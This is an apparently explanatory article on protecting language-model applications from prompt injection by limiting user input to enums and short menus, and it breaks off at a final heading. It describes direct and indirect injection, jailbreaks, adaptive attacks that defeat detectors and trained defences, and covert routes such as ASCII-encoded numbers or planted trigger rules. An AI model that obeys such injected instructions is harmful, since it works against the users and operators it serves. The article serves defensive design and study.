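# Restricting user input to typed, low-cardinality channels as a defence for systems built on language models

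## What does it mean to restrict input to typed, low-cardinality channels?

Restricting input to typed, low-cardinality channels is a way to protect software built on a language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next). The developer lets people outside the operator's control submit only values from short lists and narrow ranges instead of sentences, and ordinary code checks these values before the model processes anything.

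Two travel assistants are built on the same model. One has a text box, and a traveller types "somewhere warm in March, under £800, and my mother uses a wheelchair". The other has a menu of 200 cities, a calendar covering the next 365 days and four budget bands, so anyone using it can make only 200 × 365 × 4 = 292,000 different requests. An attacker can't enter their own text, but the traveller can't mention the wheelchair either. The method is best thought of as a trade-off because the same restriction causes both the protection and the loss.

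### How the user's text and the developer's instructions end up together

In the assistant with the text box, the developer has written standing instructions, such as to recommend trips from the catalogue and never quote below the list price. When the traveller presses "send", the application adds the traveller's sentence to the end of those instructions and passes the combined text to the model. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the user's data and ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. Larger applications insert the data into slots in a template, with the same result. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) calls the boundary between instruction and data "purely textual". The model receives one stream of tokens (words and word fragments)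 and has to infer which parts to treat as instructions.

Developers try to mark the boundary by putting separators around the user's text or labelling each stretch with the role of whoever wrote it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, explains that these markers can fail because the model processes everything in its context as a single sequence, so untrusted text can imitate trusted text and compete with it for the model's attention. The model usually follows the separators, but no mechanism guarantees that it will.

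Prompt injection exploits this with input that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the task that the developer or user set. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), distinguishes direct from indirect injection by how the input reaches the model. In direct injection, the user's own input changes the model's behaviour, as when a traveller writes something that gets the assistant to ignore the list price. OWASP also includes cases where the user triggers unexpected behaviour by accident. In indirect injection, the attacker's text arrives in other content that the model processes. For example, a hotel owner might hide instructions in the hotel's description and wait for the assistant to retrieve it.

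Writers disagree about how closely jailbreaking is related to prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past the model's safeguards and obtain content that its maker trained it to refuse. OWASP classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, treat the two as fundamentally different problems because the user is the adversary in a jailbreak, whereas in an injection a third party works against the user or the operator.

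This disagreement is partly about terminology, but it also reflects different assumptions about who can be trusted. In much of the research on agents (models that act by calling tools), the user is trusted and the threat comes from web pages and emails. Wang and colleagues, for example, label the user's prompt as trusted input. Designers of a public form that accepts only menu choices instead assume that the person filling it in may be hostile.

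The defence therefore has to be judged separately for each channel, meaning any route by which untrusted input can affect what a model reads or does. Replacing the traveller's text box with menus blocks direct injection and jailbreaks through that channel, but the hotel owner's description still reaches the model as free text and can carry an indirect injection. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 dealt with indirect injection and 17 with direct.

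### Types and small domains are separate properties

A field's type declares what kind of value it holds, such as text, a whole number, a date, or true or false. Its domain is the set of values it may take, and its cardinality is the number of values in that domain. A field can easily be typed without being low-cardinality, because software can enforce a type perfectly while leaving the domain enormous.

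| Field | Values in the domain |
|---|---|
| Boolean (true or false) | 2 |
| Enum of six named values | 6 |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 10 |
| 64-bit integer | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| String of 1 to 100 keyboard characters | about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷ |

Every row of the table has a type, but only the top three have low cardinality, meaning that a person could list the values and review each one. An enum, whose values are a fixed list of names that the developer wrote, has both properties as long as the list is short. A 64-bit integer can carry text, even though it looks like a strict numeric field. It occupies eight bytes, the same as eight characters of plain English text, so an attacker who controls the field can spell out a short word if any later step turns the number back into letters.

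Programmers knew well before language models that strings are hard to validate. SAP, the business software company, warns in its guidance that giving every input variable the type STRING makes validation extremely difficult or even impossible, because the type excludes almost nothing and its length is practically unlimited. SAP also separates a type check, which tests whether the input is a date, for example, from a range check, which tests whether that date is an accepted one. Low cardinality depends on the range check.

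An input channel's domain is the set of values the software accepts, regardless of how the input is labelled. A text box labelled "Answer yes or no" has two expected values, but if no code checks the answer, its domain is all text.

Domain sizes also multiply when fields combine. Each menu in the travel form is short, yet together they allow 292,000 requests, a capacity of about 18 bits (the base-2 logarithm of that count). That is too many to review one at a time, but the developer can review the 200 cities and the four bands, and knows that no traveller wrote any of them.

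Restricting input to a small set of values stops an attacker from composing an instruction, but the attacker can still pick the most damaging value in the set. If one of six values is "issue refund", a hostile user will choose it. Validation only checks that the value is one of the six, so someone still has to write a rule that checks whether the user is entitled to a refund.

### The older defences behind the idea

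Most of this is ordinary web security. Allowlist validation defines the acceptable input and rejects everything else, so the programmer doesn't have to predict what an attacker might send, as they would with a blocklist that rejects only known bad input. UT Austin's *Perform whitelist validation wherever possible* gives an example that is in effect a six-value enum. A short PHP program compares the submitted value with a list of six abbreviations for Star Trek series, copies it into an array of clean data if it matches, and otherwise records "Invalid Entry". The UK Department for Education's *Processing User Input (input validation and sanitisation)* similarly asks for strong typing of structured data against a defined schema, which declares the fields and what each may hold, including the permitted characters, length and pattern.

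Parameterised database queries are a better-known precursor of this defence. Applications send commands to databases in a language called SQL, and carelessly written ones build each command by pasting the user's input into it. If the input contains the right punctuation, the database parses part of it as a further command, which is called SQL injection. With a parameterised query, the developer first sends the command with placeholders, then supplies the user's values after the database has parsed it. The database therefore treats any SQL keywords in those values as data. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* makes the strong claim that the database "will always distinguish between code and data", whatever the user supplies.

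That cheat sheet also lists allowlist validation among its primary defences. Programmers need it as well as placeholders because, in most databases, a placeholder can stand for a value such as a name or a price, but not for a table name or a sort direction, which are part of the command. For those, a careful programmer checks the input against a short list. Every position in a prompt is like the sort direction, because a language model has no placeholder that would keep text from acting as an instruction, so only the short list still works.

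Language-theoretic security, a line of research associated with Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson and Sergey Bratus, treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language. That language should be as simple as possible, and a dedicated recogniser should check each input in full and accept or reject it before any other code processes it. A six-value enum is about as simple as a formal language gets. There is no agreed recogniser for English, and one for harmless English requests would be even harder to define.

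*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection to buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting (where a user's input runs as code in someone else's browser). In each case, attacker data and control information shared a channel with no structural boundary between them. Engineers dealt with the older three by adding structure: memory that cannot execute, queries with placeholders and encoded output, respectively. The paper's table lists the fix for prompt injection as "open".

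### Why a prompt has no parameterised query

The standard defence against SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published on 8 December 2025. He is the centre's technical director for platforms research, and he had noticed web security specialists assuming, because the two attacks look similar, that the same defence would work. He argues that parameterised queries work because a database already handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model has no such distinction and only predicts the next token from the text so far. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in the CV asking for approval. The model processes the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line in the same way,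 by predicting text.

Training a model to prioritise instructions, or highlighting which part is data, therefore tries to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. The preprint *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and claims to prove that perfect prevention is mathematically impossible where a model represents instructions and data in the same space without enforced separation. Even if the proof is correct, it rules out only perfect prevention. Successful attacks could still be very rare, and the result does not apply to a field through which the attacker cannot send text.

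David C's advice only partly supports using menus. He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old class of flaw in which a privileged program acts on behalf of someone with fewer privileges. He says designers should assume that the confusion will happen and put deterministic limits on what the system can do, "rather than just attempting to prevent malicious content reaching the LLM". Restricting input is one such attempt, but the ones he names in his warning are blocklists, which fail because an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways, whereas an enum leaves nothing to rephrase. His advice to limit what the system can do still applies in full to the hotel descriptions and to the traveller who picks "issue refund".

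### The record of detectors and training

There would be little reason to remove the text box if models could learn to ignore injected instructions, or if a filter could catch them reliably. Many published defences appeared to achieve this, but their designers tested them mostly against static attacks, which are fixed collections of hostile text written before the defence existed.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve defences with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees how the system responds and revises the attack. Their automated attacks repeatedly propose candidate texts, score the results and build on the best ones. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) exceeded 90% against most of the twelve defences, while most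 of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

The failures affected several kinds of defence. Two defences change the wording of the prompt, one by marking stretches of text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted part. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks, they let through as little as 1% of static attacks, but an adaptive search got past both more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Of four detectors, which are separate models that flag suspicious text, three let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks and the most resistant let through 71%.

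Nasr and colleagues explain that training on a fixed set of attacks teaches a model to resist those attacks, but an attacker can use others. Detectors struggle because many successful injections read like ordinary office instructions, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block a good deal of honest text. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports such false positives on a benchmark of 38,675 pairs of web pages, with an injection in one page of each pair. The highest-scoring detector made by prompting a general model wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of the harmless pages. Some models in the same tests recognised injections when asked to look for them but followed the same injections while carrying out a task.

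Results for twelve defences from 2025 are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that static attacks had stopped working on frontier models by mid-2025, and that even human attackers in a large public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They then built a stronger attacker from sixteen cooperating agents that share notes and have up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. The most robust model they tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of scenarios within the first 150 tries and in 66% by the end. By then, Gemini 3.8 Flash had resisted in 10% of scenarios and three open-weight models in 1% each.

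These figures come from deliberately hard conditions. The team switched off the Gemini models' usual protections, and the attacker's goal was a random, mostly harmless tool call, so a model's general reluctance to do damage gave it little help. In a smaller test on AgentDojo, against Gemini 3.6 Flash with those protections left on, a version of the attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. A defender could reasonably call that good, but it doesn't provide a bound, because success depends on the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon resisted everything that the three weaker Gemini attackers tried in 150 queries, and fell to 87% only when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon itself. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that effective defences should perhaps not rely on hardening the model alone.

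Attackers succeed more often when they can retry. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in a hundred attempts about 99% of the time, so some scenarios were evidently hard to break. For an operator whose public form lets anyone submit repeatedly, the 63% figure is more relevant than the 4.7%.

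Checks in ordinary code have performed better, though there is less evidence for them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations meant to protect secrets in the prompt from an adaptive attacker. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The only one that didn't leak, in 15,000 attacks, used application code to check each reply before delivery. The task suits that kind of check because code can look for a secret the developer already knows. An enum check has the same advantage, since the developer knows every valid answer in advance.

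It is less certain how much of this leads to real harm. OWASP's August 2026 list ranked prompt injection as the top risk to language-model applications for the third year running, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that recorded incidents are still relatively few. An operator with little at stake could therefore decide to keep the text box.

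### What OpenAI recommends

OpenAI gives developers this kind of advice about both user input and the inside of an agent. For user input, its *Safety best practices* says that validated dropdown fields, such as a list of films, "can be more secure than allowing open-ended text inputs". The page also suggests milder measures, such as limiting how much text a user can enter and narrowing the range of inputs. A length limit makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out, because the attacker can still write sentences.

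OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* applies the idea between the steps of an agent, where one model call feeds the next. A step that has processed an email or a web page should pass on only specific structured fields, with enums, fixed schemas and required field names, so that an attacker has no free-form channel for sending instructions to later steps. The page describes this as eliminating such channels, but later says that structured outputs and isolation "greatly reduce, but don't fully remove" the risk.

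Part of the gap between those two statements comes from the difference between type and cardinality. A fixed schema can require a field called "notes" and declare it a string. A reply that fills "notes" with an attacker's paragraph has the right field names and types, so it passes validation. An enum in place of the string would have stopped it. OpenAI recommends "enums or validated JSON" (JSON is a common format for structured data), and a developer who treats the two as interchangeable can follow that advice exactly and still leave a free-text field inside the JSON.

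## How does a request made only of menu choices reach the model?

A developer can keep free-text fields out of a schema by using a schema format that has no text type. AI Query Layer, an open-source Java library, uses such a format. *Preventing Prompt Injection by Design* (Baatth, 2026) introduced the library in April 2026. The developer lists a request's fields in a file, and every field must be an enum. The library rejects any string field when the program loads the schema.

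Baatth's example is a schema for a financial analysis tool:

| Field | Permitted values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| intent | analyze, summarize, compare, forecast, explain | 5 |
| asset_class | equity, bond, etf, mutual_fund, crypto, commodity | 6 |
| topic | portfolio_performance, risk_assessment, market_outlook, valuation, dividends, tax_implications, sector_analysis | 7 |
| time_horizon | intraday, short_term, medium_term, long_term | 4 |
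| output_format | json, markdown, table, bullet_list | 4 |

The first four fields are required and the output format defaults to markdown, so there are 5 × 6 × 7 × 4 × 4 = 3,360 possible requests.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user picks "analyze", "equity", "risk_assessment" and "long_term" from menus on a web page and ignores the format menu. The browser sends four field names and their values to the server, where the application passes them to the library.

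The library first fills in defaults, which sets output_format to markdown. It then validates the request, which passes because the schema declares every field in it, each value is on its field's list and no required field is missing.

Next, the library builds the prompt. Baatth says it consists of "enum literals", the value names in the schema, but doesn't show a finished prompt. For this request, it could be as simple as "Analyze the long-term risk of equities. Reply in Markdown." A developer who wants more control over the wording could map each value to a phrase, such as long_term to "over the next ten years". Finally, the library sends the prompt to the model's provider and returns the reply to the application.

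Suppose the same request arrives with the intent "hack_system". That isn't one of the five values, so validation fails with the error INVALID_VALUE and the library never calls the model. A whole paragraph of instructions in the same field would fail for the same reason, as would the misspelling "analize". The check only compares strings, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack. OWASP's *Reviewing Code for Data Validation* ranks exact matching against a finite list as the strongest of four validation strategies.

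Rejecting undeclared fields matters as much as checking values. OWASP's *C5* (2018) describes web applications that automatically copy every submitted parameter onto a user's record, so an attacker can add "privilege=admin" to a request and become an administrator. A loop that pastes every field it receives into the prompt would be the equivalent mistake here. An attacker could then add a field called "notes" and write anything in it, even though all five declared fields are enums. The Department for Education standard allows software to either reject unexpected parameters or drop them. AI Query Layer rejects the whole request, which also alerts the operator to the unexpected field.

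All of this checking must happen on the server. A menu in a web page limits what an ordinary visitor can click, but an attacker can skip the page and send the server a request containing any text. MDN's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, therefore recommends checking in the browser to help honest users correct mistakes, and checking again on the server for security. It adds that a value the menu never offered is a strong sign of an attack, because nobody could have selected it by using the page normally. A text box gives the operator no such clear signal, because hostile and honest sentences arrive in the same way.

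WordPress' *Validating Data* also warns that checking input against a list of safe values requires strict type checking, because crafted input can otherwise pass and still do harm. In older versions of PHP, a loose comparison treats the string "1 ignore the above" as equal to the number 1. If the program then puts the submitted string into the prompt, the attacker's words go in too. The program can avoid this by inserting the matching value from the developer's list instead.

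Rejected values need care too. When validation fails, AI Query Layer returns the reason, the field name and the value it received, and Baatth considers it an advantage that developers can log all three. OWASP advises against storing rejected data without sanitising it, because the attacker may have wanted it stored. If the operator later has a model summarise the error log, the attacker's text will reach that model.

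### What the sender can and cannot control

Whoever sends the request can only choose one of 3,360 prompts and can't add their own text, as long as the validation code is correct and the developer puts nothing else from outsiders in the prompt.

It also assumes that each request starts afresh. If an application kept the conversation going, a user's two requests could form 3,360 × 3,360, or about 11 million, different sequences. The second call would also include the model's first reply, which nobody had reviewed. The interface that Baatth shows for connecting a provider takes a standing prompt and a user prompt but no conversation history, so a developer would have to add it.

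Baatth lists keyword filters, separators around user text and instructions to ignore malicious input as bypassable, but says the library's enum validation is not, because "there is nothing to inject". That is fair for the five fields if the code works as described, though it applies only to what goes into the model. Baatth calls the library a defence-in-depth measure rather than a complete security solution.

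Some of the limits that Baatth lists follow from trusting the schema. An attacker who can edit the schema file can add values to it, so the file needs the same access controls as source code. A carelessly chosen list of values also protects very little, however strictly the software enforces it. The library also doesn't check the model's answer. The finance schema names three fields that the answer should contain (result, confidence and disclaimer), but the application has to check the answer before relying on it. The library doesn't retry after a network failure either, which affects reliability more than security.

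Baatth recommends the library for analytics, search, triage and classification, particularly in regulated industries, and advises against it for chatbots and questions about documents. Triage and classification fit less well than this suggests, because the material to be classified, such as a customer's email, usually still has to reach the model as text, even if an enum specifies what to do with it.

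AI Query Layer appears to have had no independent evaluation, and Baatth reports no tests of it against attackers, so the case for it rests on its design. This is less of a weakness than it would be for a detector, because an engineer can read the code and confirm that a string comparison comes before the model call. The engineer does need to check, since a gap in one of the checks described above would undo the guarantee.

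### Reviewing and testing every prompt

Baatth argues that a compliance team can read the schema file and know exactly what can reach the model. To know this exactly, the team would also need to read the template or code that turns values into sentences. Together they contain 26 values and some connecting words, which someone could read in a few minutes.

Checking each menu value separately can miss problems that appear only when the values are combined. "Forecast", "crypto" and "intraday" each look harmless, but together they produce a request for same-day predictions of cryptocurrency prices, which a regulated firm may not want to publish. "Dividends" makes sense as a topic for shares but not for a commodity such as copper. There are only 3,360 prompts, so a reviewer can read every one in 28 hours at 30 seconds each.

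Reading the prompts still doesn't reveal what the model will answer. A developer could run all 3,360 and inspect the replies, but model output usually varies between runs, so one acceptable reply doesn't show that the next will be acceptable.

Suppose a tester runs one prompt ten times and all ten replies are fine. If the prompt's true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of ten clean runs is (1 − p)¹⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 26%. The tester has therefore shown, at 95% confidence, only that the prompt fails no more than about 26% of the time.

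If all n runs are clean, the upper bound is about 3/n. A 1% bound therefore takes about 300 clean runs per prompt, or about a million for all 3,360 prompts. Baatth's sample configuration caps each reply at 1,024 tokens, so the test could produce about a billion tokens of output, and a person or program would have to judge every reply.

Even a million clean runs would leave some doubt, because the 95% confidence applies to each prompt separately. If every prompt failed 1% of the time, about 165 of the 3,360 would still pass all 300 runs by luck. To be 95% confident about all the prompts at once, the tester can divide the permitted 5% chance of error by 3,360. Each prompt then needs 1,106 clean runs, which makes about 3.7 million in total.

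The operator needs to know the failure rate of the worst prompt, because an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. Estimating the average failure rate across prompts would take much less testing, but the average can be low even when one prompt often fails. Suppose 3,359 prompts never fail and one fails half the time. The average failure rate is about 1 in 6,700, and a test that ran every prompt three times would be expected to find one or two failures in 10,080 runs. An attacker who found the bad prompt could submit it repeatedly and succeed about half the time.

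Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how far an average can hide this kind of problem, though with a different task. They gave four small models 1,500 questions about photographs, then distorted the image, the wording of the question, or both. Each question had 40 versions with a single distortion and 400 that combined an image distortion with a text one. They looked at the questions that a model answered correctly in the original and all 40 single-distortion versions. The two Qwen models failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions, but they failed at least one combined test on 26% and 29% of the questions.

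These models have at most 8 billion parameters, and random typos and blur are not menu choices, so the percentages don't carry over to a finance tool, although the arithmetic behind them does. With 400 combinations per question, failures that are rare among combinations can still affect a large share of the questions. The result also suggests that checking the 26 enum values one at a time could miss failures, since every affected question had passed all of its single-distortion tests.

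Greedy decoding removes the randomness by making the model always pick the most likely next token. This makes results more stable, but a single run still doesn't settle whether a prompt is safe. When Wan and Wang reran the Qwen models' failures under this setting, about 90% recurred, and between 0.3% and 0.6% of a matched set of passes turned into failures. Any result also applies only to the model tested. Baatth presents being able to switch providers by changing one line as a convenience, but the testing has to start again after a switch.

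### Storing one reviewed answer per prompt

If the full list of prompts is known, the developer can generate the answers in advance and have a person correct and approve each one. When a request arrives, the server validates the five values, looks up the matching answer and returns it without calling the model. AI Query Layer calls the model for every request, so a developer would have to build this part separately.

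The statistics above don't apply to stored answers, because the reply no longer varies. It takes hundreds of runs to notice that a prompt's live answers fail 1% of the time, whereas a reviewer can read a stored answer once and know exactly what every user will receive. An attacker who picks the worst of the 3,360 still gets an answer that a person has approved. The reviewer can make mistakes, but anyone who spots one can correct it permanently.

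The work is manageable for this schema. The output format affects only the presentation, so ordinary code can turn one answer into a table or a bulleted list. That leaves 840 answers to write, and reviewing them at three minutes each takes 42 hours.

The developer can shorten the list by ruling out combinations that make no sense. For example, removing dividends for commodities eliminates 20 of the 840. Software testers routinely use such constraints. In an example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), 34 of the 36 possible combinations are valid. Baatth's schema has no rules linking one field to another, so the application would need to enforce them.

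Stored answers go out of date. An explanation of how tax applies to bonds might last until the law changes, but an intraday market outlook may be useless by the afternoon. The schema has 30 requests for an intraday outlook, ignoring format, and someone would have to review those answers at least daily. A question about the performance of the user's own portfolio can't have a useful shared answer. A developer could keep live calls for these cases and use stored answers for the rest, which would leave far fewer prompts to test repeatedly.

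### How the number of combinations grows

All of this depends on the list staying short. Suppose the finance firm adds menus for country, industry and currency, each with 20 values. The total becomes 3,360 × 20 × 20 × 20, or about 27 million requests. Reading every prompt for 30 seconds would take 224,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work for one person. Running each one 300 times would take about 8 billion model calls.

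As with the travel form, a reviewer can still read the individual values, now 86 in total, and the sender still writes none of them. But adding menus that would look ordinary on a financial website has left the firm unable to examine every prompt and every answer.

Software engineers had this problem long before language models, and they usually handle it with combinatorial testing. The tester chooses a number t and makes sure every combination of values from any t fields appears in at least one test. In pairwise testing, where t = 2, one test has to include "crypto" with "intraday", another "crypto" with "dividends", and so on. The finance schema has 267 such pairs. Each request has five fields and therefore contains ten pairs, so a small set of requests, called a covering array, can cover all 267.

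The smallest possible array depends on the fields with the most values. There are 7 × 6 = 42 ways to combine a topic with an asset class, and one request can contain only one of them, so pairwise testing needs at least 42 requests. The same reasoning gives these minimums for other values of t:

| Combinations covered | Original five fields | With three more fields of 20 values |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair (t = 2) | 42 | 400 |
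| Every triple (t = 3) | 210 | 8,000 |
| Every set of four (t = 4) | 840 | 56,000 |
| Every set of six (t = 6) | not applicable | 1,680,000 |
| Every possible request | 3,360 | 26,880,000 |

Real arrays are often larger than these minimums. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains a tool for building them, says their size is proportional to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of fields, v is the number of values in each, and t is the number of fields covered in combination. By this formula, adding fields increases the size relatively little, whereas doubling the values in every field multiplies a pairwise array by four and a six-way array by 64.

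The case for stopping at a small t comes from past software failures. In the papers collected in NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, one factor or two interacting factors triggered most failures, and no failure involved more than six. NIST reasons that if every failure involves at most t factors, testing all combinations of t factors is "in some sense equivalent to exhaustive testing".

That reasoning is weaker for a language model because the evidence comes from ordinary programs, where a fault typically depends on a few specific conditions and appears whenever they hold. A model processes the whole prompt together, and nobody has shown that its failures depend on six choices or fewer. Its failures may also appear only in some runs. Pairwise testing might include "crypto" with "intraday" in just one request, and a single clean reply to that request is weak evidence that the pair causes no failures.

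Wan and Wang tested pairwise arrays. They described each combined distortion by four factors: the type and strength of the image distortion, and those of the text distortion. An array of 25 tests covered every pair of values, but on average such arrays found only 53% to 57% of the Qwen questions that failed under at least one of the 400 combinations. Trying the strongest distortions first found 65% to 68% with the same number of tests, and ordering tests by where other models had failed found about 80%. A developer who can run only a limited number of tests might similarly do better to start with combinations that a reviewer finds worrying, or that caused trouble for an earlier model, than with tests that cover pairs evenly.

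Covering larger combinations would catch more, but the computation required rises with t, as *TestifAI* (2026) notes for image and other deep-learning systems. Six-way testing of the enlarged finance schema needs at least 1.68 million prompts, or about 500 million model calls at 300 runs each. Testers also have to determine the expected result for every input, as Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2008) point out in *Automated Combinatorial Test Methods*. That is simple when a program should return a particular number, but for "forecast the long-term outlook for bonds", a tester would first have to decide which of many possible answers are acceptable.

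## How much can an attacker say through a small channel?

The number of permitted requests also limits how much a sender can communicate. A sender who fills in a field with N possible values conveys only which value they picked, which is at most log₂ N bits of information. Doubling the number of values adds one bit to the limit. If the sender fills in the field k times, there are Nᵏ possible sequences, so the limit is k times as large.

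| Channel | Distinct messages | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| One yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| The finance schema's five menus | 3,360 | 11.7 bits |
| One 64-bit integer | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 64 bits |
| Twenty slots, each filled from a 100-word menu | 10⁴⁰ | about 133 bits |
| 200 characters from a 27-symbol alphabet | about 2 × 10²⁸⁶ | about 951 bits |

A reviewer can read the 100-word menu in a minute, but users can fill the 20 slots in 10⁴⁰ ways, and some of the resulting strings may read as instructions. The number of slots affects the channel's capacity much more than the size of the menu does. Doubling the menu to 200 words adds 20 bits, while doubling the slots to 40 adds 133.

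*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that the capacity of a deterministic program is the logarithm of its number of possible outputs. A program that compares a submitted string with six permitted values and replaces anything else with "invalid" has seven possible outputs, so it passes on at most 2.8 bits, however long the string is.

A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry, and the average can be far lower. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) describes a program that checks a random 64-bit password. The reply is almost always "wrong", so it conveys about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average. If both replies were equally likely, it would convey a full bit. For a menu that an attacker can use, capacity is the safer figure, because the attacker can choose a value that honest users almost never pick.

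### Small answers can also reveal secrets

Most research on quantitative information flow, the field that produced these results, is about secrets leaking out. The same counting applies when an attacker can observe something the system does, such as answering yes or no.

Shannon's standard measure averages over many uses of a channel. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains why this can mislead when an attacker sees only one output, and presents Smith's alternative, min-entropy leakage. This measures how much an observation improves the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* (2015) calls that chance the secret's vulnerability. Before the observation, it is the probability of the secret's most likely value. Afterwards, it is the attacker's average chance of success when making the best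 guess for each possible output. The leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first.

If a four-digit PIN is chosen at random, an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. Learning whether the PIN is below 5,000 raises that chance to 1 in 5,000, which is a leak of one bit. A yes-or-no answer can at most double the attacker's chance on average, but the answers to fourteen well-chosen questions are enough to identify the PIN.

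This limit also applies to attackers who want something other than an exact guess. According to *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016), the maximum min-entropy leakage of a channel is also the maximum under any other way of scoring what the attacker gains from the secret. A reply with N possible values can therefore multiply the attacker's expected gain by at most N. A designer can rely on this limit without knowing what the attacker wants, but even a reply with two possible values could double the expected gain, which could be serious if the secret is valuable enough.

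### How small messages add up

A yes or no field carries 133 bits over 133 requests if something keeps the answers together. A conversation does this when the application sends earlier turns back to the model, and stored memory does it across sessions. A single request can also carry that many bits if the schema accepts a list of values with no maximum length.

Ten turns with the finance schema carry 117 bits, nearly as much as the twenty-slot channel in the table. Capping the number of turns limits this total. If the application resends only the last two requests, each model call receives at most 23.4 bits of the user's choices. The model's earlier replies may still carry information from older turns, so the developer would have to drop those replies too.

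Lists need a similar cap. Suppose a field accepts tags from a menu of ten. A list of fifty tags carries about 166 bits, while a list of up to five carries 16.8. If the software also removes duplicates and sorts the tags, only 638 different lists remain, or 9.3 bits. Sorting doesn't affect honest users if the order of their tags has no meaning.

Limits on each user don't help when the model receives many users' values together. Suppose a shopping assistant reads a product's last 100 ratings, each from one to five stars, and a seller controls all 100 accounts. The ratings in order carry 232 bits. If the software passes on only the number of ratings at each level, the capacity falls to about 22 bits. If it passes on only the average, rounded to the nearest half star, the capacity is 3.2 bits.

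Adding up the capacities of several channels gives a safe upper limit on their combined leakage, but that limit may be much too high. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) gives an example in which ten copies of a noisy channel together leak 0.13 bits, while the limit based on capacity is 4.1 bits. However, the lower figure depends on how likely each secret is, and an attacker composing a message can choose the inputs that get the most information through.

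Noise doesn't prevent communication either. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) explains that, by Shannon's coding theorem, a sender can make errors as rare as they like if they use a noisy channel enough times and stay within its capacity. If a yes or no answer comes out wrong 10% of the time, its capacity falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits. An attacker who wants to send 100 bits then needs about 190 answers instead of 100.

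Some repeated messages come from the software itself. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found an example in CaMeL, a defence in which a model writes a program for the task before any untrusted data reaches it. CaMeL's security check blocks or allows each attempt, and the result can depend on a secret. Ordinary Python code outside the check then retries failed attempts. A single blocked attempt reveals one bit, which most systems of this kind tolerate, but an attacker who can keep triggering retries could extract the whole secret one bit at a time. A limit of three attempts would restrict this leak to at most three bits.

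### Can a number carry an instruction?

A channel's capacity measures how many different messages a receiver could tell apart. To act on a message, the receiver also needs a rule for decoding it. For example, a program that reads the bytes of the 64-bit integer 8,031,718,527,682,045,029 as ASCII, the standard code for English characters, gets the word "override", while a program that adds the integer to a total uses it only as a number.

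A number can carry an instruction if something downstream turns it into one, and applications often do this deliberately. If the prompt template defines option 3 as "issue a refund", a user who sends 3 has given an instruction, although the developer wrote it.

The model may also have learned the code in training. The numbers 105, 103, 110, 111, 114 and 101 spell "ignore" in ASCII, and language models are trained on a lot of ASCII. A field for forty sensor readings between 0 and 127 can hold a forty-character sentence. Nobody appears to have tested how often a model asked to average such readings would decode the sentence and obey it. This seems unlikely, but more plausible if the prompt asks the model to look for patterns in the data.

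A sender and receiver can agree on a code beforehand, as players of the online game Toontown did with furniture. A model normally has no such agreement with an attacker, but the attacker may be able to supply the code through another channel. For example, a document could tell an assistant to forward the latest invoice whenever a customer's rating is 7. If the assistant reads that document and later receives a 7, the one-digit field triggers an instruction that arrived as free text.

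A number from 1 to 10 is safe to treat as a choice if the developer has fixed what each value means and no untrusted text can change it. A 64-bit integer or a long list of small integers needs more care.

### Why few bits can do a lot of harm

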